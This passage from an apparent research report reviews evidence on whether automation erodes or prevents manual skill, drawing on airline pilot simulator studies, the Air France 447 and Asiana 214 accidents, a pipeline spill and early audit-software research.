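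Some operators made the generational prediction themselves. One experienced man told her that newcomers would need more written down because they would not know the process in their guts. He could not see how they would learn to run a pulp mill if they learned only what the computers told them. His worry goes beyond what the joystick results cover, because the Illinois students who steered and those who only watched saw the same screen, whereas the mill operators had known sounds and smells that never reached the control room.

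Zuboff observed and interviewed workers during the changeover, when the control rooms were still full of people who had worked by hand. Her evidence shows what those people believed they knew, but not whether their successors ran the mills worse. To test that, a researcher would have to give the same simulated faults to operators with and without manual experience. But the veterans would usually be older and have spent more years with the plant, and some of the weaker ones would have left. To separate the effect of manual work from that of long service, the researcher would need to compare newcomers and veterans with equal time in the control room, or two similar plants that automated at different dates.

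## Are pilots trained in automated cockpits worse at flying by hand?

Airlines offer a better test of the generational prediction than pulp mills do. Every airline pilot takes regular simulator checks, which record exactly how far the aircraft strays from its path, and logs hours on each type of aircraft. Automated airliners also arrived gradually, so for a few decades pilots who had started on older jets worked beside pilots who had flown little except automated ones. Concern about pilots' skills continues. In The New Indian Express' *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026), the safety consultant and former Boeing instructor Mohan Ranganathan said that pilots rely too much on automation and are gradually losing their manual skills.

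The first pilots of the automated Boeing 767 came from older aircraft. In a survey that Curry published in 1985, 63% of them believed their own flying skills had suffered, yet 87% tried to fly by hand as much as possible on every trip. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) suggests that these crews had the confidence to switch the automation off because they had years of manual flying experience. Newer pilots might lack that confidence, fly by hand less often and so grow less confident still.

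### What a pilot still does by hand

Several systems now do work that pilots used to do. Besides the autopilot and the flight director, an airliner has an autothrottle, which sets the engine power. The flight management computer stores the route the pilots enter before departure and guides the aircraft along it. An alerting system monitors the instruments and engines and warns the crew of failures.

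Pilots can switch most of these systems off separately, so "flying by hand" covers several jobs. A pilot who turns off only the autopilot moves the controls but can still follow the flight director's marker. With the flight director off too, the pilot flies on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and deciding how to respond. Without the flight management computer, the crew must also keep track of where the aircraft is and what comes next. Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, told Inside Science that pilots "have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it". That picture is much the same as Bainbridge's working storage.

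On a routine airline flight, pilots normally hand-fly little more than the take-off and the last part of the landing. How much more they do depends on the airline, the route and the pilot. Ebbatson reports that one of the two most prominent low-cost airlines in Europe encouraged its crews to fly by hand wherever possible, while the other discouraged it. Many arrival routes are now so intricate that they are hard to fly without automation. Airlines also analyse recorded flight data, and pilots may hesitate to practise hand-flying because the recording will show their mistakes.

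### Old cockpits and new ones

In an early comparison, published in 1995 and described by Ebbatson, Veillette tested two groups of airline pilots who flew different versions of the same basic jet. One had mechanical gauges and little automation, and the other had computer screens and a great deal of automation. In a simulator, both groups followed a course and flew an instrument approach, a descent to the runway using instruments rather than the view outside. The pilots from the automated version strayed significantly further from the ideal path. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, the pilots had not volunteered, so the result cannot come from confident pilots choosing to take part.

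Veillette sorted the pilots by the cockpit they were flying at the time and did not collect detailed records of their careers. A captain who had spent twenty years on older jets before changing to the automated version would have been in the same group as a young pilot who had never flown anything else. The gap could therefore reflect deskilling, never-skilling or a lack of recent practice. Performance within the automated group also varied widely, and Veillette had no way to explain why.

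For *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight Skills*, Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006) collected career details from 110 airline, corporate and military pilots who were preparing for job interviews at a large airline. Of these pilots, 64% had at least 100 hours in glass cockpits, which have computer displays. Each pilot spent an hour in a training device with old-fashioned round dials and no autopilot or flight director. The session included a take-off, a complicated departure, a holding pattern and at least one approach in poor visibility. An instructor rated how well the pilots scanned their instruments, kept within set limits, moved the controls smoothly and followed procedures.

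According to the article's abstract, pilots who are likelier to use automated modes have weaker manual skills, but the results are milder. Hours in glass cockpits did not predict worse handling, and pilots with more of them knew instrument procedures better. Pilots who more often flew raw-data approaches moved the controls more smoothly, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in smoothness between pilots. Ebbatson adds that the ratings came from an observer whose consistency nobody had checked. The pilots had learned to fly at colleges, small flying schools or training centres, or in the military, but Young and colleagues did not compare them by training route, so their study cannot separate the effects of first training from those of later habits either.

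Pilots' own opinions are not enough to answer the question. In a 2008 study by Gillen, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 pilots at US airlines flew basic instrument manoeuvres without a briefing. Haslbeck and colleagues note that these pilots performed below the standard for certification and overrated their own flying. The pilots had between two and 16 years of experience, and Gillen did not compare them with pilots who had a different kind of early training.

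### A whole career or the past month

Ebbatson's own experiment comes closest to comparing the effects of early experience and recent practice. Its 66 pilots, aged 25 to 56, all flew short routes in Boeing 737s for one airline, and ranged from new first officers with 500 flying hours to captains with almost 18,000. Some of the older pilots had begun on jets such as the BAC 1-11, while others had spent nearly their whole careers in automated aircraft. Some younger pilots had started on older aircraft at small airlines or freight companies. Experience of unautomated aircraft therefore did not simply rise with age, as experience of manual work does in many workplaces.

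The pilots had just finished their annual licence check when Ebbatson gave them a harder exercise in the same simulator. One engine had failed, and the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle did not work. The pilots had to slow down, join the approach in cloud and follow two radio beams towards the runway, one for left-right guidance and the other for height. They were still in cloud at the point where they needed to see the runway, so they had to climb away on one engine. An examiner graded the flying, and Ebbatson measured how far the aircraft strayed from its path and how much the pilot moved each control. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, fewer and smaller corrections are usually a sign of skill.

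The examiners rated 78% of the pilots at the level the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but weak. Neither total flying hours nor the training route to a licence predicted performance. After allowing for total hours, Ebbatson compared two kinds of manual experience, career hours in unautomated aircraft and the number of extended manual approaches in the past month. On an extended manual approach, the pilot switched off the autopilot by about the start of the final descent. The pilots had flown an average of three of these approaches in about 25 flights, and some had flown none.

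Pilots who had recently flown more manual approaches held their speed more steadily on the way down (correlation 0.44). Career experience had no measurable link with how accurately the aircraft followed its path, but it was linked to how pilots moved the controls. This link was clearest in the climb-away on one engine, when the added power swings the nose sideways and the pilot must hold it straight with the rudder pedals. Pilots with more hours in unautomated aircraft made smaller corrections there (correlation 0.51).

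Ebbatson concluded that practice in recent weeks matters more than a long career of flying by hand, and published the results with colleagues in *Ergonomics* in 2010. The figures support this less firmly than later citations imply. The published correlations and probabilities suggest that Ebbatson used a more lenient statistical test for recent practice than for career experience. Under the stricter test, recent practice has five significant links with performance and career experience has six. There were 74 measures, so chance alone would produce about four significant links.

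The two strong correlations are less likely to be due to chance. Speed control on an approach, which pilots can practise every week, correlated with recent practice. Climbing away on one engine, which pilots rarely do outside a simulator, correlated with experience on the old aircraft. The generational prediction would lead us to expect early manual work to have a lasting benefit in a rare emergency, but the evidence for this is one correlation in a small sample, and no other study here retested it.

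Pilots also have some choice in how much they fly by hand. Some of those who switched off the autopilot ten times in a month probably did so because they were good at flying by hand and enjoyed it. Ebbatson's measurements all came from a single session, so they could not be used to separate this effect from the effect of practice on skill.

### Many landings or few

Ebbatson recommended repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who may fly only six or eight flights a month and share the landings with colleagues. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots whom a European airline's rostering department had picked at random. They compared the pilots by rank (captain or first officer) and by fleet (the short-haul Airbus A320 or the much larger long-haul A340). Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and reported the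 averages for each group.

| Group | Pilots | Age | Total flying hours | Landings flown in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| A340 first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| A320 captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| A340 captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

In a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing, in gusty wind and low cloud. The pilots had to fly the approach on raw data as accurately as they could, and the simulator recorded how far they strayed from the two radio beams.

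The four groups let the researchers separate the effect of recent practice from that of time since flight school. On each fleet, captains had finished flight school about 12 years earlier than first officers but had flown about as many recent landings. Long-haul and short-haul pilots of the same rank differed greatly in recent landings but by only about six years in time since flight school. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with the long-haul pilots flying less accurately. Rank and age had only minor effects. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicts this kind of skill better than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the aircraft type.

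Every pilot with few landings also flew the bigger aircraft, so Haslbeck and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate practice from aircraft type. An A340 weighs over four times as much as an A320 and responds to its controls with more inertia, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues argue that the extra weight might even help in gusts. Long-haul pilots were also less inclined to keep correcting small errors in height and more inclined to let a steady error stand, which saves effort. Part of their larger error could therefore be a habit of tolerating it. To remove the doubt, a researcher could give some long-haul pilots a few weeks of short-haul flying and test them again in the aircraft they started with.

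Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had earlier compared the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains averaging 50 years old and 30 short-haul first officers averaging 30. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours and had left flight school about 20 years earlier. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits of a licence test.

The young first officers did much better than the captains, but this doesn't refute the idea that each generation flies worse than the last. The first officers had learned to fly by hand only four or five years earlier and still landed an aircraft every other day, while the captains landed one about every nine days. If the captains had brought a special skill from an earlier period, too little practice had hidden it. Haslbeck and Hoermann recorded how long ago each pilot left flight school, which reflects forgetting but is little help in judging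 whether pilots who trained in the 1980s learned something that later trainees did not.

### The hands and the thinking

The studies so far mostly measured control of the aircraft. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, also tested pilots' thinking. They recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. In a simulator, the pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A second pilot carried out their instructions but offered no other help.

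The pilots' hand-flying skills were in reasonable shape. On the arrival, with the autopilot and flight director both off, they missed only one of 48 course assignments by a margin that mattered in practice. They missed more speeds and altitudes by hand than on autopilot, but the difference was not significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with everything switched off. Casner and colleagues compare these results with an experiment published in 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures had faded badly.

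The pilots did far worse when Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and made them navigate from older radio beacons. They still knew how to tune the beacons and fly towards them, but they lost track of what had to happen next. Four forgot to set the final course printed on their chart and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the approach. Three descended below the lowest permitted altitude. Only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, the approach and the climb-away without making any of the errors on the researchers' list.

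The pilots were also weak at diagnosing failures. The researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and made instruments fail. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are close to losing lift. Half of the 16 pilots set it off four or more times.

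Every couple of minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether their thoughts were on the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their attention drift lose the habit of following the flight. But pilots who find navigation hard might also drift for that reason, and a sample of 16 is too small to show whether the drifting or the difficulty came first.

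The study shows that these 16 pilots performed weakly, but it did not measure a decline, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by beacon and nobody had tested the 16 when they were younger. All of them said they had received considerable training in raw-data flying and in navigating by beacon, and 13 said they had also received considerable training in handling puzzling instrument readings. None had kept up beacon navigation. This fits Bainbridge's claim that people lose knowledge they do not use, so the pilots are, if anything, a case of deskilling.

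Casner and colleagues' reassuring result about manual control assumes that pilots first learned the skill thoroughly. They warned that the findings might no longer hold if airlines or flying schools cut back on basic hand-flying.

### Cadets who went almost straight to the airliner

Some airlines hire cadets, who have little or no flying experience, and train them for an airline job from the start. Other pilots join an airline only after thousands of hours in small aircraft, in the military or at other airlines. Cadets are the closest thing to a generation that went straight to automation. Comparing the two groups within one airline also removes much of the confounding in the earlier studies, since both fly the same aircraft for the same employer.

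*Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013), a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, compared cadets with experienced entrants at three airlines. It used the scores that the airlines' own examiners had given pilots on ordinary flights and in simulator checks, which included emergencies. Both groups eventually reached the required standard, but they differed in how many pilots exceeded it.

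At the first airline, cadets had joined with an average of 246 flying hours and experienced entrants with 3,826. In the simulator, 73% of cadets and 88% of experienced entrants exceeded the standard on a normal landing. On an instrument approach, 69% of cadets and 91% of experienced entrants did. The second airline supplied checks from five years after its pilots had joined. Its experienced entrants had joined with far more hours, 6,734 on average, and most had come from other airlines. Five years in, the cadets tended to score a little lower, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any manoeuvre or measure of technical skill. The remaining difference was in how they worked with the rest of the crew.

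Comparing the two airlines only suggests that cadets catch up in five years, because the airlines were different and had different examiners. Results within the second airline also suggest that handling improves with experience. Among its first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours, all of whom had been cadets, 16% exceeded the standard for handling the aircraft, against 69% of those with more hours, though the low-hour group had only 19 pilots. If handling does improve with time in the job, flying an automated airliner teaches much of the handling skill that cadets lack when they arrive.

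The scores came from a five-point scale that Todd and Thomas collapsed into three levels, which could easily miss modest differences. They had found earlier that first officers with few hours kept the autopilot on until the aircraft was significantly lower than those with more hours did. The less experienced pilots flew just as well on the technical measures, but they got less practice at flying by hand, as Ebbatson had feared.

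None of those cadets held the multi-crew pilot licence, which takes the idea furthest. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, introduced it in 2006. Wikander and Dahlström, in *The Multi Crew Pilot Licence*, write that the industry agreed the existing training, then almost 70 years old, had reached its limits, and that the licence was a response to this. The traditional route prepares people to command a small aircraft alone before teaching them teamwork, while the multi-crew licence trains them from the start as airliner co-pilots.

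The multi-crew licence requires at least 240 hours of training and the commercial licence at least 250, according to an ICAO comparison, so they differ more in content than in length. Multi-crew trainees spend much more of their time on simulated airline flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, their hours include time spent monitoring rather than flying, and instructors judge them mainly by whether they can do each part of the job.

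The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected to the change. According to FlightGlobal, it thought regulators should have phased in the heavier reliance on simulators, with a trial to show that it produced equally capable pilots. ICAO officials could later point to weaker evidence than such a trial would have provided. Rosenkrans (2014) reports that high shares of trainees finished their courses and met their airlines' expectations, and that captains generally accepted the graduates and sometimes preferred them. But captains mostly see first officers on uneventful flights, so their approval is little evidence of how the graduates perform when the autopilot fails.

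*A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL* (Balkan, Soran and colleagues, April 2026) offers a much better comparison. It used 15 months of flight recordings from one airline fleet, ending in March 2025, to compare 123 first officers who held the multi-crew licence with 251 who had trained traditionally. The researchers counted how often the aircraft went outside set limits per thousand flights. The multi-crew group had significantly fewer hard landings and fewer landings that touched down too far along the runway, and also did better on stall warnings. Balkan and colleagues concluded that their results do not support the claim that the licence harms manual flying.

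This is evidence against the simplest fear, that a simulator-heavy course produces pilots who cannot land an aircraft. It is weaker evidence about how well they take over when automation fails, because landing is the one part of manual flying that pilots still practice regularly in the automated job, and recordings of ordinary flights contain few cases in which a crew lost its automation. Pilots were also not randomly assigned to the two courses, so the airline may have picked stronger candidates for one of them. All of them were first officers in 2024 and 2025, so few can have begun their careers on unautomated airliners, and Balkan and colleagues were therefore comparing two ways of training the same generation.

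Even holders of the multi-crew licence first learn to fly by hand in a light aircraft. Their course includes less of this than the traditional one, but they have still felt a real aeroplane respond to their hands and had an instructor correct them. No airline employs pilots who have only ever supervised an autopilot. Evidence from pilots can therefore show the effects of doing less manual work before an automated job, but not of doing none.

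### First training against recent practice

The effect of training in automated cockpits is hard to separate from the effect of age. Pilots who started on older jets are now old, decades out of flight school and usually captains, often on long-haul routes where they rarely land. Pilots who started on automated aircraft are young, recently trained and often on short routes with many landings. A straightforward comparison therefore favours the young for reasons unrelated to the type of aircraft they learned on. Ebbatson's sample was unusual because it contained young pilots with a manual background and old ones without it. Airlines could assemble few such samples today because so many of the pilots who flew the older jets have retired.

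Ebbatson proposed testing the same pilots repeatedly as they moved from older aircraft to automated ones. That would measure deskilling well, but it could not detect never-skilling, since all the pilots would have learned to fly by hand. A test of the generational prediction would need pilots of similar age on the same aircraft, with the same number of recent manual approaches but different early careers. They would have to handle a failure that they do not meet in their normal work.

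There is fairly good evidence that recent practice helps pilots fly by hand. Young and colleagues, Ebbatson, and Haslbeck and Hoermann used different simulators and measures, and in each case pilots with more recent hand-flying practice flew better in some respect. Each study has a rival explanation, but the explanations differ, and it would be odd if they all biased the results in the same direction. Among working pilots, the effect on aircraft control is usually modest, and most still meet the standard.

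There is little sign that pilots trained in automated cockpits fly worse by hand once they are settled in the job. Cadets in Australia met the same standard as experienced entrants, and the multi-crew pilots landed more safely than their colleagues. Ebbatson's result on the rudder is the main hint that flying older aircraft gives a lasting advantage. One premise behind the prediction, that the job gives no practice, is only partly true, because pilots in automated cockpits still get some practice with the controls.

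If pilots trained in automated cockpits lack manual skills, the gap is much more likely to be in navigation and diagnosis than in flying by hand. None of Casner's pilots practised navigating without the computer, and even those who had once learned the skill thoroughly did it poorly. But Casner and colleagues tested no one from the newer generation, and the cadet studies did not test whether cadets could manage without the flight management computer.

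## If hand-flying has weakened, why has flying become safer?

Airline pilots have handed more of their work to automation since the 1980s, and fatal accidents have become much rarer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal accidents among Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers, including cargo versions, fell from 0.39 per million flights in 2005 to 0.09 in 2025. Many pilots who had started on older jets retired during those twenty years. If their successors had been much more dangerous, the rate should have stopped falling.

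The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, uses a broader count. According to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024. Eight were fatal. Deaths still rose from 244 to 394 because of two crashes. One bad accident can change a year's total that much, so Airbus compares aircraft types by their ten-year average.

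### Four generations of jet

Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit and control technology. The fatal accident rates below are ten-year averages. For the first two generations, they are the last averages Airbus gives, from when those jets were going out of use.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (to 1981) |
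| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (to about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Computer screens, flight management computer | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 (to 2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Envelope protection stops the computers from carrying out a command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, for example by making it fly too slowly to stay up.

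The comparison between the third and fourth generations is the fairest, because both rates come from the same ten years, but it still needs some caution. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025, so Airbus is partly describing its own aircraft. Airlines that buy new aircraft may also be better run than those that fly old ones. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 that crashed in India in June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Including that accident would raise the fourth generation's rate by less than 0.01.

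Airbus gives part of the credit to regulation, training and safety culture, but it also links two large improvements to particular technologies. Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between the second generation of airliners and the third, which introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings. Fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth, which introduced envelope protection. Terrain warnings leave the flying to the crew, and envelope protection works while a pilot is steering by hand, so much of the gain in safety did not require pilots to fly less by hand.

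### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the July 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the computers turned off the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

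The aircraft was cruising steadily at 35,000 feet and would have stayed close to that height with almost no input. The co-pilot who was flying moved his stick from side to side, nearly as far as it would go, to keep the wings level, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but he corrected it only partly. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. Soon the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

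The stall warning may have misled the crew. The computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the airflow whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up. Bainbridge had described an operator who cannot tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from his own last adjustment, and the alarm's design made it harder for the pilot to tell.

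The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained, for high altitude, in flying by hand or in the procedure for lost airspeed readings. It wrote that manual handling "cannot be improvised", and that training did not make up for pilots' "lack of experience on conventional aeroplanes". Air France's own safety review, written after earlier events, had found that its long-haul pilots and pilots trained from scratch sometimes had poor flying skills.

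The three pilots' careers differed in a way that bears on the generational prediction. The co-pilot flying the aircraft was 32 and had 2,936 flight hours, and the other co-pilot was 37 and had 6,547. Both had learned in light aircraft, and the younger also held a glider licence, but the only airliners either had flown were the fourth-generation Airbus A320, A330 and A340. The captain, aged 58, had flown propeller aircraft, the first-generation Caravelle and an early Boeing 737. His simulator training had included a stall at 33,000 feet in 1990 and a flight with unreliable airspeed in 1997. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at about 10,000 feet. Their A320 courses left out the unreliable-airspeed exercise, but both did it in a simulator in the months before the accident, knowing the scenario beforehand.

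This accident fits the prediction best, but not perfectly. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not recognise the stall either. He had missed everything that led up to it, and the warning kept stopping and starting, so his failure is weak evidence about his skill. Earlier flights are more informative. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also often ignored the procedure and doubted the stall warning, but their flights did not stray seriously from their path, so the same weakness had usually done no harm. The BEA did not sort those crews by whether they had flown older aircraft.

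### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The weather was clear, but the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it.

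*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the approach. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. He had already entered 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing, so the aircraft began to climb instead. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The pilot flying believed it would hold 137 knots, but the speed had fallen to 114 knots when the instructor beside him pushed the levers forward, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

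Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible, and the airline did not encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights. Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy* adds that the rules allowed some manual flying, but pilots almost always kept the autopilot and autothrottle on. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash* reports testimony that an Asiana captain had made fewer than five manual landings in three years.

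The NTSB judged that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more during training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. A slide in NTSB's *Operational Factors* describes him as "experienced" but lacking "critical flying skills". The official list of contributing causes includes his inadequate training in visual approaches, the complexity of the autothrottle and the crew's fatigue, but not Asiana's automation policy. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) nevertheless asked the airline to change that policy and have its pilots fly by hand more, in training and on ordinary flights.

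The pilot flying was 45 and had 9,684 hours, only about 33 of them in the 777. He had never flown before Asiana hired him as a cadet in 1994. His career fits both never-skilling and deskilling, because nobody has published how much he flew by hand on his earlier aircraft. The instructor, a former air force pilot with 12,307 hours, was on his first flight as an instructor. He also failed to watch the speed, so his case is evidence of lost practice or fatigue rather than of the generational prediction.

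Pilots who did not grow up with automation can also make this kind of mistake. In his tribute to Bainbridge, Strauch describes a DC-10 that ran off a runway in New York in 1984 after a faulty autothrottle let it land 30 knots too fast. Almost all airline pilots at that time had begun on aircraft with far less automation. A Boeing 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in 2009, killing nine people, after its autothrottle let the speed fall too low. Both crews had left the speed to the system and stopped checking it.

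### Seventeen hours of alarms

Strauch's account of a pipeline spill shows the same trouble in a control room, where the work takes no manual skill. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms went off almost at once in the control centre, hundreds of miles away in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the cause was a column separation, a gap that opens in the flow where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The remedy is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the break.

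The operators called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. According to the investigators, a subordinate in effect became the leader of the team because he had an explanation to offer. The control room learned what had happened only after more than 17 hours, when an employee at the site called. By then over 800,000 gallons had escaped, and the clean-up cost more than a billion dollars. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge cannot take over either. Strauch doesn't describe the supervisors' careers, so we can't tell whether they had forgotten how to read such alarms or had never learned. The operators had trained on simulators, but the sessions had become routine and did not prepare them for this spill.

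### Fewer accidents, worse takeovers

Strauch accepts that accidents at airlines, refineries and nuclear power stations have become rarer, which is compatible with everything he says about failed takeovers. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said of the Asiana crash that designers had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types", according to WGBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014). Automation makes flying safer if it prevents more accidents than those new errors cause.

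The number of accidents from takeovers equals the number of takeovers multiplied by the share that crews mishandle. The invented figures below, all per million flights, show how accidents can fall while skill gets worse.

| | Accidents without a takeover | Takeovers | Share mishandled | Accidents from takeovers | All accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | 2.0 | none | none | none | 2.0 |
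| Reliable automation, practised crews | 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Reliable automation, unpractised crews | 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unreliable automation, unpractised crews | 0.1 | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With reliable automation, the unpractised crews are ten times worse at taking over than the practised ones, yet their flights are still ten times safer than flights by hand. Half of their remaining accidents come from bad takeovers, so restoring their practice would cut their accidents by almost half. The real figures follow a similar pattern. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal losses of control fell by 72% in twenty years, but that loss of control was still the biggest cause of fatal accidents over that period.

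The bottom row shows how much the argument depends on reliable automation. If the system hands control back to the crew twenty times as often and crews are no better prepared, flying becomes slightly more dangerous than it was by hand. Frequent takeovers would also give crews practice, so the increase in danger might be smaller. The same calculation matters for AI tools, which may need correcting far more often than an autopilot does.

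Nobody knows what share of takeovers crews mishandle, because successful ones don't appear in accident records. Automation can also hide a weak pilot for years, while his flights count as safe. Strauch describes a captain who had twice failed flight examinations, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and who usually let the autopilot fly them. On his aircraft, the pilot had to control the speed even with the autopilot on. One snowy night in 1994, in cloud near Columbus, Ohio, he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

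Ten-year averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Airbus gives the fourth generation a rate of zero for fatal losses of control in the past decade, but Air France 447, a fourth-generation aircraft, crashed too long ago to count. Past rates don't cover a fault that affects many aircraft at once, either. Suppose a software error made 1,000 crews take over on the same day. If crews mishandled one takeover in 1,000, one aircraft would crash; if they mishandled one in 100, ten would, more than three times as many fatal accidents as Airbus counted in all of 2025.

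The safety record also comes from crews who learned to fly by hand and still practise in simulators, and investigators have kept asking for more practice. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended compulsory, regular exercises in handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude. By the time the NTSB reported on Asiana 214, American regulators had already issued guidance and a new rule supporting regular hand-flying. The low accident rates of recent years may partly result from such changes, so they are not evidence that airlines could safely let manual skill disappear.

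## What happened in professions where newcomers had software from the start?

Every airline pilot has flown a small aircraft by hand, so cockpit studies cannot show what happens to people who never do the work manually. Since the 1990s, however, large audit firms have given their staff software that does part of the reasoning, and a recruit may never do that part alone. Accountants, investment bankers and surgeons have also gone through changes that leave juniors with less of the work from which their seniors learned. Researchers have studied these professions on a much smaller scale than pilots and have seldom measured skill directly, but some of the people they studied had never done the task the old way.

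### A prediction from accounting

In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which concerns professionals who use intelligent decision aids. These programs lead a user through a judgement, such as how risky a company's accounts are, and recommend an answer. According to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), the theory holds that people come to rely on an aid when the task is complex, they know the program well and it suits the way they think. An earlier paper from the same team, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), quotes the theory's prediction that the longer and more widely people in a field use an aid, the less their knowledge grows and the less the field advances.

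*Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) uses "deskilling" to mean both the fading of old knowledge and what medical writers now call never-skilling. Accounting researchers had the idea of never-skilling about 25 years before the term existed.

The theory also covers workers Bainbridge did not discuss. Her plant operators lost practice because they sat and watched, but an auditor with a decision aid is busy all day and can still miss out on practice, because the program does the detailed work that builds expertise.

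### Auditors without their software

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are reliable, and begins by working out what could go wrong in that business. The big audit firms built software to guide staff through their methods, partly to save time and partly to produce consistent records for regulators. Some of these systems leave the auditor more freedom than others. *Audit support systems and decision aids* (Dowling and Leech, 2007) examined the software at five international firms and defined how restrictive each system was.

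For *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) tested auditors from three international firms. They asked each auditor to list, without the firm's software, the main business risks shared by clients in an industry the auditor knew well. An auditor of airlines might list a jump in fuel prices. Auditors whose usual software gave them little support listed more of the relevant risks than those whose software gave them more.

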